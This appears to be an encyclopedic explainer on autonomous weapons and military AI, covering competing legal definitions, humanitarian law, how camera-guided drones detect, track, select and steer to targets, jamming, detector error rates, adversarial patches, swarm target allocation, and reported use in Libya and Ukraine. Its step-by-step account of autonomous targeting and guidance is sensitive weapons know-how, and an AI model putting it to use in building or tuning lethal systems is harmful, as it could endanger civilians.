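# Autonomous weapons and military AI as a dual-use problem

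## What autonomous weapons and dual-use AI are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies have relied on such weapons since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, and better sensors and machine learning now make them usable against more kinds of targets in more environments. Autonomous weapons are one part of military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, lists the other parts in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject: systems that support military decisions, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

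### Competing definitions

The phrase "select and engage" comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the directive's wording as the model of a "standard" view shared by many states, scholars and campaign groups. The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. All tanks of a given model don't count as such a group, so a weapon left to find tanks of that model on its own would be autonomous.

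The ICRC's definition uses the same two verbs and adds what happens after activation. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon strikes when a sensor reading (heat, shape, weight, a radio signal) matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not know beforehand which person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC sees this lack of knowledge as the root of the legal and ethical problems.

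Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and on 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a characterisation of them. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed to it. According to the text, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technical components "operating together" that together "is capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with fatal results without a human operator intervening. The working text is not binding, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that in November the member states only opened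 a path towards an agreement.

Four weapons illustrate the differences. The first is an ordinary landmine with a pressure fuse. The second is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for the close defence of ships, which the US Navy and more than twenty other states have adopted. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), it carries out every step from search through firing to kill assessment without operator input. The third is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s that homes in on radar emitters. A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. The fourth is a drone with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers it over the final stretch, without a radio link, to a target its pilot has already marked. The entries for the UN text are inferences from its wording and from the chair's explanation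 of it.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC definition | UN text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out of scope: the directive exempts mines | Autonomous | Doubtful: does a fuse "identify" anything? |
| Phalanx, running automatically | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Autonomous | Covered if it can kill |
| Harpy | Arguably autonomous | Autonomous | Covered if it can kill |
| Drone finishing its dive on a marked target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous on that ground alone | Probably not covered |

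A landmine fits the Pentagon's definition well enough, since a footstep sets it off without an operator, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. At the UN talks in September 2025, delegates argued over the verb "identify" for much of a week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The draft at the time had only "select and engage". The chair restored "identify" that December in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair also added a subparagraph to calm fears that the word would narrow the definition.

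With Phalanx and Harpy the doubt concerns loss of life. Both weapons are for use against objects, and a definition that turned on purpose might leave them out. The chair closed that route before the group adopted the text. In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair records that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that the purpose of the design is irrelevant. Lundgren and Wood object that this makes the category far too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people there. They are right about the debris. But the American and ICRC definitions contain no condition about lethality at all, so the UN text is hardly broader than they are on this point. (Read literally, Lundgren and Wood add, the standard view would also cover combat dogs and the "bat bombs" of the Second World War.)

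The drone seems an easy case as long as the marked target stays put. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder one, in which a brigade launches a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected them. The directive does not settle the question, and neither does the UN chair's distinction between a group that people have themselves determined and a class within which the system finds its own targets.

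A deeper disagreement is whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its owners let it do. The American arms company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission under an operator's supervision. In the field, an operator must still approve each attack, *Just Security* reports, drawing on a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. *Just Security* therefore treats the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one, which is consistent with the Pentagon's phrase "is intended to". The UN chair's reading considers only capability, so a defence ministry could call the same drone semi-autonomous at home but have to count it as a lethal autonomous weapon in Geneva.

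States have also used definitions to avoid the subject. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood class this with what they call the "demanding" view, and complain that it suited a political aim but described almost nothing. The ministry has since softened its definition.

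### Autonomy, AI and the human in the loop

None of the three definitions mentions AI. A landmine contains no computer, and a gun that shoots at missiles can work from fixed rules about speed and heading. The ICRC states that an autonomous weapon may, but need not, rely on AI. Military AI also has uses that do not involve autonomous weapons. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses machine learning to detect and classify objects in drone video and satellite images, and produces annotations for human analysts.

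Sari observes that older systems have mostly attacked missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Machine-learning software that can recognise targets in shifting, cluttered surroundings encourages use against other targets and in other places. The ICRC also worries about weapons that learn and change how they function after activation, because the user can no longer predict what they will do.

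It is also misleading to call a whole machine autonomous, because autonomy belongs to particular functions. A drone may hold its course, avoid a hillside and fly home by itself, yet play no part in choosing what to attack. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them by itself, so autonomous navigation is not enough. Some weapons meet this definition in only one mode of operation. Whether a given drone is autonomous can therefore be answered only for a specified function and mode.

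Academic writers classify human control by the person's place in the decision loop. A person "in the loop" either selects the target or approves the machine's choice before any force is used. A person "on the loop" watches while the machine selects and attacks targets, and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", their influence ends once they activate the weapon in a certain area against a certain class of object, before any target has been selected. *Just Security* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. Operator-supervised weapons still count as autonomous under the directive.

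The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases and crewed vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave a human supervisor the least time to object. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because these weapons fire at materiel and a slow response may get the crew killed. Still, a supervisor described as "on the loop" may not have time to intervene. The Pentagon directive's general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", has no agreed definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level varies with circumstances.

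### The targeting cycle and decision support

Armed forces usually select and strike targets through a series of steps called the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target through identifying, choosing and striking it to assessing the result. Sari describes the version in NATO doctrine. For targets known in advance, the commander first issues guidance on what to look for. Analysts locate candidates, describe them and work out what each contributes to the enemy's operations. Reviewers check whether the intelligence is sound and current, and whether the candidate is a lawful military objective. Staff rank the targets that pass, and commanders approve some of them for attack. The crew carrying out the strike must then make a positive identification, confirming that what is in front of them is the approved target. Targets that turn up too late for this process go through a compressed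 sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess.

An autonomous weapon takes over part of the targeting cycle, near the end. People, perhaps with the help of other software, have already chosen the class of object to attack, and the weapon compares its sensor data with a profile of that class. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automatic, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because a human has chosen the category. This seems right as a description, but it does little to answer the ICRC, because an officer who has chosen "armoured vehicles" has not looked at the specific vehicle that the weapon hits.

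A decision support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action, which a person then approves or rejects. It can work at any stage of the cycle, and armed forces already use it at most of them. It produces assessments and recommendations, not physical effects. Sari and the ICRC both distinguish it from autonomous weapons because a person must make at least one decision between its output and any use of force. The distinction is less clear in practice, however, and Sari grants that some tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software has already picked.

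In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for extending the usual definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that directs weapons. They want the Pentagon to make this change when it updates Directive 3000.09, as a presidential memorandum ordered in June 2026. They reason that the directive's test concerns the human role in targeting, not what the system is made of. If software fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when to strike without an operator's approval, it selects and engages targets, and a definition limited to the drone would miss the system that makes the lethal decision. They would therefore count "any agent" that meets the test, whether it sits in a munition or commands one.

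The argument is convincing for software that runs from detection to strike unattended, but Bondar and Mande only expect such software soon and do not report that it is in service. They are less clear about tools that still wait for a person's approval. Their proposed definition keeps the words "without further intervention", which would exclude those tools. But they then add that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include all of those tools and much else.

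Lawyers have usually defined a weapon system more narrowly. Sari finds that military manuals take it to mean the weapon together with the components directly necessary for it to operate. Earlier UN drafts followed this definition by requiring components to be "functionally integrated". That excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text uses "operating together" instead. The chair maintained that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!, because in a network where any sensor may feed any weapon, a component might count merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to give that component the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires for new weapons. The UN wording may therefore already do part of what Bondar and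 Mande ask for, though it is not clear that the delegates intended this.

### Two meanings of dual-use

Export control officials call an item dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. The item may be a physical good, software or technical know-how. A thermal camera, for example, can find a lost hiker or an enemy patrol. The label isn't a criticism of the item, but it means that the exporter may need a licence to sell it. The authorities then consider who is buying the item and how they intend to use it.

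In research ethics, dual-use research is work with a legitimate aim whose results somebody could misuse to cause harm, whether or not the misuse is military. The standard examples come from biology, such as experiments that make a flu virus spread more easily in order to learn how pandemics start. In AI, this sense often overlaps with the export-control sense, but not always. Software that predicts when a transport aircraft's pump will fail is dual-use to an export official, but few ethicists would worry about it. A published method for picking out one face in a crowd may worry an ethicist a great deal, even where no export rule applies to it. The export-control sense is the relevant one when civilian parts and models are used in weapons.

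### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to all means of warfare, whatever name a state gives them. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops and is protected again once it returns to carrying passengers.

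Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Bombing one supply lorry beside a crowded market would break this rule, even though the lorry is a lawful target.

The rule of precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target and calling off the attack if the facts change. For example, a crew that sees a family walk into the building it is about to hit must delay the strike if it can.

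All three rules require a judgement about a particular target at a particular time, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not have that target in view. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess before activation whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Sari doubts that they can complete this assessment so early, because the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object under attack, which nobody has identified when the weapon is activated.

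## How an autonomous weapon finds and attacks a target

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. A pilot stood by with a working radio link but never took over. The drone was an ALMA from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, running software from Scaleout Systems, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the test. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the button that started it. The software also relied on a map that a human had drawn, as Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

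Weapons that find their targets by camera mostly follow the same steps. Suppose an officer releases a similar drone over a square of open country, four kilometres on a side, with permission to attack tanks there for the next twenty minutes.

### From camera to impact

Before launch, people choose the drone's sensors, load its maps and draw the boundary of its search area. Once launched, the drone first needs to know its own position, because its permission to attack depends on where it is. Satellite navigation provides the position. If someone jams the signal, the onboard computer can instead compare the camera image with stored pictures of the ground. Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian guidance research.

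Each image then goes to a detector, a neural network trained on pictures in which people drew and labelled boxes around objects. The detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "tank, 0.91" or "lorry, 0.64". A score of 0.91 means that the object closely resembles the tanks in the training pictures. It can be read as a 91% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked the detector's scores against known answers in similar conditions.

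People decide which classes the detector learns, which pictures it learns from, and how high a score must be to count as a detection. Raising this threshold makes the weapon miss more tanks, while lowering it makes the weapon mistake more sheds and tractors for targets. The training pictures matter at least as much. The makers of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that this would be less than ten hours of film and doubt that it is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary much more than neighbouring frames of a film. But a buyer can learn very little from the number of frames without knowing how many landscapes, seasons and vehicle types they cover.

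A single image isn't enough to steer by, so a tracker links the boxes over time. It predicts where each box should appear in the next image, matches the prediction with what the detector returns, and gives the matching box the same identity. This lets it keep following a tank that smoke briefly hides. People set how many images must agree before a track counts, and how long a track may last without a new detection. If they set that time too long, the tracker may give the tank's identity to something else that comes out of the smoke. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. A lost track would explain this, though the footage alone can't prove it.

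Next, the software uses a rule to check every track against what the officer has permitted. In the example, the label must be "tank", the score must have stayed above the threshold for long enough, the position must lie inside the square, and the twenty minutes must not have run out. If several tracks pass, the software chooses among them using a preset order of priority, as in the Swedish test. The rule is a software version of the ICRC's target profile, and at this step the weapon selects its target.

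The list of classes a weapon is permitted to attack should be shorter than the list its detector recognises. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Recognising a minivan is useful if the targeting rule then excludes it. An ambulance parked beside a tank has no effect on the attack unless somebody wrote that case into the rule.

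Finally, guidance turns the track into steering commands. Guided missiles have long used a rule called proportional navigation, which relates the weapon's turn to the line of sight between weapon and target:

turn rate = N × rotation rate of the line of sight

Designers usually set N between 3 and 5. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the weapon and target are on a collision course, so the rule keeps turning the weapon until the rotation stops. The rule does not require the target's speed, even when the target is moving. CSIS found that the drone modules of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law divide the work in a similar way: one algorithm follows the target, another handles the flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Before launch, people can still set the angle of attack, the fuse setting and the deadline for an operator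 to call off the weapon.

### Why jamming leads to terminal guidance

A pilot who flies an attack drone by video needs a radio link that carries commands out and pictures back. A jammer drowns out the link by transmitting on the same frequencies. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, which helps the defender most at the end of the flight. If a drone is 300 metres from a jammer beside its target and 10 kilometres from its pilot, and both transmitters have equal power, the jammer's signal at the drone is about (10,000 / 300)² ≈ 1,100 times stronger than the pilot's. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Hills may also cut the link as the drone descends, and a signal delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit under manual control.

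Terminal guidance removes the need for a link over the last stretch of the flight, which Breaking Defense (2025) puts at 100 to 1,000 metres. In the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, the pilot flies to the area by video, finds a target with the help of an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and activates the lock. The onboard software then flies the drone and continues the attack even if the link fails. While the link holds, the pilot can still adjust the aim, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank. Such modules can be cheap (The Fourth Law's costs $50 to $100), and CSIS credits autonomous navigation with several times as many successful strikes.

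Both armies have also turned to drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers did so partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. Terminal guidance does not help when jamming cuts the link before the drone nears its target. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, so pilots struggled to keep their drones connected after launch.

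The VGI-9 partly deals with jamming through a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed zone. If the pilot's picture does not come back then, only the onboard software can find the target. Jamming is therefore a reason to let the weapon fly the last few hundred metres itself and, once defenders jam a wider area, to let it search for the target too. As of June 2026, pilots in Ukraine still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final part of the flight, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026).

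### Locking on and searching

When a person marks the target, the software only has to find the same object again in the next image. It doesn't need to identify the object, and a simple tracker can follow a patch of pixels whatever they show. Searching for a target is much harder, because the software must classify every object that comes into view and could misclassify any of them.

An officer who releases a weapon that searches for its own target has approved only a description of that target, whereas a pilot who marks a vehicle has seen it and what was next to it, though perhaps poorly and through a bad camera.

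Wood and colleagues find that the marketing term "last mile" autonomy covers two different kinds of weapon. Some select the final target themselves within narrow limits that people have set, as anti-ship missiles do when they pick one vessel from a group. Others switch to autonomous operation only as a fail-safe when the link fails. If a drone loses its link and continues towards the tank its pilot marked, it is still attacking a target that a person selected. But if it finds that the tank has gone and looks for another one, it becomes a searching weapon in mid-flight, and people have to decide before launch whether to allow that.

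Some drones can apparently both find a target and complete the attack. A Ukrainian brigade said in March 2026 that its Bumblebee drones distinguish a particular target from a whole database, lock on and finish the attack, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). On 6 July, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this attack and several others and concluded that AI chose the final target. This evidence comes from one side in the war. If the conclusion is right, the drone was searching for a target, and the collision suggests that its software did not guide the final approach well.

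### The same detector in two places

A weapon that searches for its targets can still select many wrong ones when its detector is good. Suppose the search area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks, and the detector finds 95% of the tanks but mislabels 1% of the other objects as tanks. It flags 95 tanks and 99 other objects (1% of 9,900), so slightly more than half of the weapon's targets are false positives.

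Now release the same weapon where there are 100 tanks and only 100 other objects, such as a desert road with an armoured column on it. The detector again flags 95 tanks, but only one other object. About 99% of its targets are right. In general, if an area holds T tanks and N other objects, and the detector flags a share r of the tanks and a share f of the rest, then

share of targets that are right = rT / (rT + fN)

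The detector determines r and f, but T and N depend on the place. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines the change between the two areas as a "label shift", in which the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same. So even if a manufacturer honestly reports 95% and 1%, the buyer still does not know how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing.

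For nine in ten of the targets the weapon selects in the larger area to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%. An officer could achieve a similar effect by drawing a smaller boundary around the tanks, if their location is known. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the false positive rate, f, stays at 1% everywhere. It will probably be higher among combine harvesters than among sand dunes.

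The harm also depends on what the 99 objects are. If they are boulders, the army has wasted 99 munitions, but if they are buses, it has killed many civilians. The same detector can therefore be acceptable over the desert road and unacceptable over a district with ordinary traffic, so testing the detector alone can't establish whether it is acceptable in a particular place. Having a person mark each target avoids most of this problem, though human reviewers also make errors.

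### How well detectors work from the air

Assuming that a detector finds 95% of tanks is generous compared with the results of recent public tests. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on military footage from STORE, a non-public European dataset that none of them could have been trained on. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and self-propelled howitzers. Some were behind trees or in snow and rain.

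The team tested each detector as downloaded and again after extra training on VisDrone, a civilian collection of drone images from Chinese cities. They measured average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, across the whole range of confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%. The results below are for the best versions of four detectors, with RT-DETR in two sizes. In these results, a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

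| Detector | From the air, as downloaded | From the air, after VisDrone | From the ground, as downloaded | From the ground, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (R50) | 17.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| RT-DETR (R101) | 18.7% | 25.8% | 29.7% | 21.9% |
| D-FINE (M) | 16.9% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| YOLO-World (X) | 15.8% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| YOLO11 (X) | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |

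The extra training improved every detector's performance on images taken from the air but worsened it on images taken from the ground. The detectors did worst on small objects. On a stricter measure that also rewards closely fitting boxes, none reached 10% on small objects seen from above, although before the extra training all of them scored at least 58% on large images of people.

"Small" here means fewer than 32 by 32 pixels, and even a tank can appear that small. If a camera covers an angle of 60 degrees in an image 640 pixels wide, a tank seven metres long is 32 pixels long at about 120 metres and about four pixels long at a kilometre. A longer lens extends the range but narrows the view, while a sharper camera extends it but adds to the computing load.

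These scores do not translate directly into the 95% and 1% of the example. Liezenga and colleagues point out that some boxes failed only because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to someone aiming at the tank. They also recorded all the aerial footage in France and all the ground footage in Norway, so the effect of viewpoint cannot be separated from that of location. They conclude that training on military images remains crucial, and armed forces that have such images should do better than these figures. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much better. Ukrainian developers and officials told CSIS that recognition worked at one kilometre on average in combat and at two in ideal conditions. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones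 could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain part of the gap.

VisDrone has no tanks, so for the test Liezenga and colleagues had to merge military and civilian vehicles into one class called "vehicle". A detector with only that class cannot support a rule that allows attacks on tanks but not on cars. They accept that a human operator would have to judge what the vehicle was.

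### Unfamiliar conditions, decoys and deliberate deception

Detectors become less reliable when scenes differ from their training images, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Snow on ground that was green in the training set can cause it, as can a new paint scheme. Software can detect such shifts and raise an alarm, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that evaluations of this software measure its accuracy and neglect how long it takes to decide. For a weapon, the delay could make the alarm useless, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers its last 200 metres in ten seconds.

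Ordinary clutter causes errors too. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that finds landmines from drones and ground robots, records false positives where the background has shapes or textures like a mine's. A deminer loses a few minutes checking a false positive, but a weapon with the same fault would attack the object it misidentified.

In war, the enemy also causes such errors on purpose. Both Russia and Ukraine deploy inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and camouflage their real equipment. CSIS describes decoys as one of the most pressing problems for target recognition, but also says AI can recognize decoys that fool people. Both can be true, because a detector trained on pictures of last month's decoys may well spot them better than a tired human does, until somebody builds a different decoy. So Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models on new footage from the front.

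A subtler method is the adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a particular kind of neural network fail. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested patches on models small enough to run on a device's own computer, including InternVL3-2B, which handles both images and text. On the kind of images the patches were designed for, the model failed in 57.7% of cases, nearly always by omitting the object. On street scenes from the self-driving car company Waymo, which the patches were not designed for, it failed in only 35.4% of cases, and omissions fell to 4.6%. In the remaining failures, the model put the box marking the object in the wrong place or on a different object, an error that later software cannot detect.

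In a weapon, a misplaced box would be worse than a missed target. If the detector misses the tank, the tank survives, but if it puts the box in the wrong place, the rule and the guidance proceed as normal and the weapon hits something else. The conventional detectors in the test, including YOLO11s and RT-DETRv2, still mostly failed by missing objects on the Waymo images, which is a reason for weapon designers to prefer them over models that also handle text. This result may not carry over to a battlefield, though, because the images show street scenes.

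### Why identical copies fail together

Copies of one detector make the same mistakes, while soldiers tend to make different ones. Suppose each of ten gunners independently has a 1% chance of mistaking a certain bus for a military vehicle. The chance that all ten get it wrong is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. Ten drones that carry the same network and view the bus from the same angle return the same answer, so the chance that all ten get it wrong is still about 1%, and a second drone is no check on the first. Over a long war, the drones and gunners may make the same number of errors on average, but the drones' errors come in clusters.

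A single drone's tracker that requires agreement between twenty images filters out random flicker, but it can still mistake a shed for a tank if the shed looks like one in all twenty.

Finding these shared weaknesses before the enemy does is slow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tries to automate the search by using a model that handles images and text to find groups of pictures that share a feature and that a classifier repeatedly misclassifies. The study compares dog breeds, which have plenty of good pictures, with military vehicles, whose pictures are poorer and cover far fewer environments. A fault that appears only in an environment missing from the collection will therefore stay hidden until the weapon is in use.

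An opponent who discovers such a fault can exploit it against the whole fleet until the next update. This is another reason to encrypt onboard software, as Ukrainian firms do. CSIS explains their encryption mainly as protection against copying. Armed forces could also use a mix of detectors, or require matching detections from a thermal camera and an ordinary one. Both remedies add cost and weight, which are hard to justify on a drone that flies only once.

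### How a swarm divides its targets

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another while they fly, so a large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that the Chinese state company CETC lists autonomous networking among the key features of a swarm and warns against being impressed by hundreds of drones in the air.

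In the simplest form of multi-drone attack, a person chooses the target and assigns each drone a point to hit, and the drones handle only the terminal guidance. At a demonstration in Maryland by the drone software company Auterion, an operator looked at a British tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of pixels on it and pressed one button. Five drones each locked onto a patch, flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another with chalk charges, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article.

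Software can also divide the targets among the drones. For example, drones A and B might have two permitted targets, a rocket launcher and a lorry. A is one kilometre from the launcher and two from the lorry. B is two kilometres from the launcher and five from the lorry. If each drone took the nearest target, both would attack the launcher and the lorry would escape. A swarm that minimises the total distance sends A to the lorry and B to the launcher, for a total of four kilometres. A common alternative is an auction, in which each drone broadcasts a bid for each target and the lowest bid wins. If the drones bid their distances and the launcher comes up first, A wins it and B has to fly five kilometres to the lorry. The total rises to six kilometres, but an auction is quick and needs no central computer.

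To do either, the drones have to share some information by radio: their positions, their remaining battery, what they have detected and where, and which target each has claimed. These messages are much smaller than video, so they can get through on a link that would be too weak for a pilot. People decide beforehand how valuable each kind of target is and how many drones may attack one. Small Ukrainian swarms running software from the American company Swarmer also decide among themselves which drone attacks first and when, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. Some coordination doesn't need radio. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 an electronic warfare expert observed six Russian drones with wings of different colours, which they could use to recognise one another.

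Wood and colleagues single out the behaviour of an armed drone that has lost contact with its swarm or the swarm's leader. It may attack a vehicle that another drone has already destroyed, or continue an attack after the others have been ordered to stop. Designers have to choose in advance whether it should complete its last assignment, fly home or crash harmlessly, and in an area full of jammers it will often have to follow that instruction. A working link can also be dangerous because it can spread errors. If one drone misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher and the others accept the report without checking it, several drones can attack the bus.

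## Where autonomous weapons have been used and who is buying them

The autonomous weapons with the clearest record of use are defensive. Besides Phalanx, they include systems that protect tanks by shooting at incoming missiles, such as the Israeli Trophy and the Russian Arena. A grenade launched from 200 metres away reaches a tank in about a second, so the crew can't approve each shot. These weapons mostly fire at munitions, not people, but they still make mistakes. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, running automatically, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds, though nobody was hurt.

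The evidence is much weaker for weapons that search for people or vehicles to attack.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of autonomous weapons use comes from a short passage in a 548-page report from March 2021 by the panel of experts that monitors UN sanctions on Libya. The passage, the main part of which is reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of the UN-backed government drove back the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find"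 capability.

The Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish state-owned company STM, has both manual and autonomous modes (KPBS, 2021). The panel's "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone carried out any particular attack, and "remotely engaged" would normally imply an operator. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do, not what one did in a specific attack. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) points out that the panel also did not state for certain that such a weapon killed anyone.

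Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied the drone could strike autonomously. A manufacturer's denial is weak evidence by itself, but a drone that needs no data link may just be finishing its dive on a target that a pilot marked. Only the word "find" in the passage suggests that the Kargu-2 did more. The passage therefore supports the claim that a weapon with an autonomous mode was probably present in Libya, but it does not establish that the weapon chose and killed a person.

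### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Until the summer of 2026, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone can fly parts of its route by itself, but a person mainly controls the final approach, CSIS found. The Lyutyi reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Routes for such drones often have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. One Lyutyi operator described receiving a 15-to-20-page, minute-by-minute mission plan.

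Much of the automation is in intelligence work. The Ukrainian program Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian calls and picks out names and places, and its founder estimates that this cuts human labour by 99%. In air defence, Ukraine introduced human-piloted interceptor drones in August 2025, and by June 2026 its AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, a New York Times article reposted by JL (2026).

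Attacks without soldiers on the ground do not always involve autonomous weapons. In December 2024, Ukraine used dozens of ground robots and drones, and no infantry, to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. CSIS reports that people steered the machines remotely.

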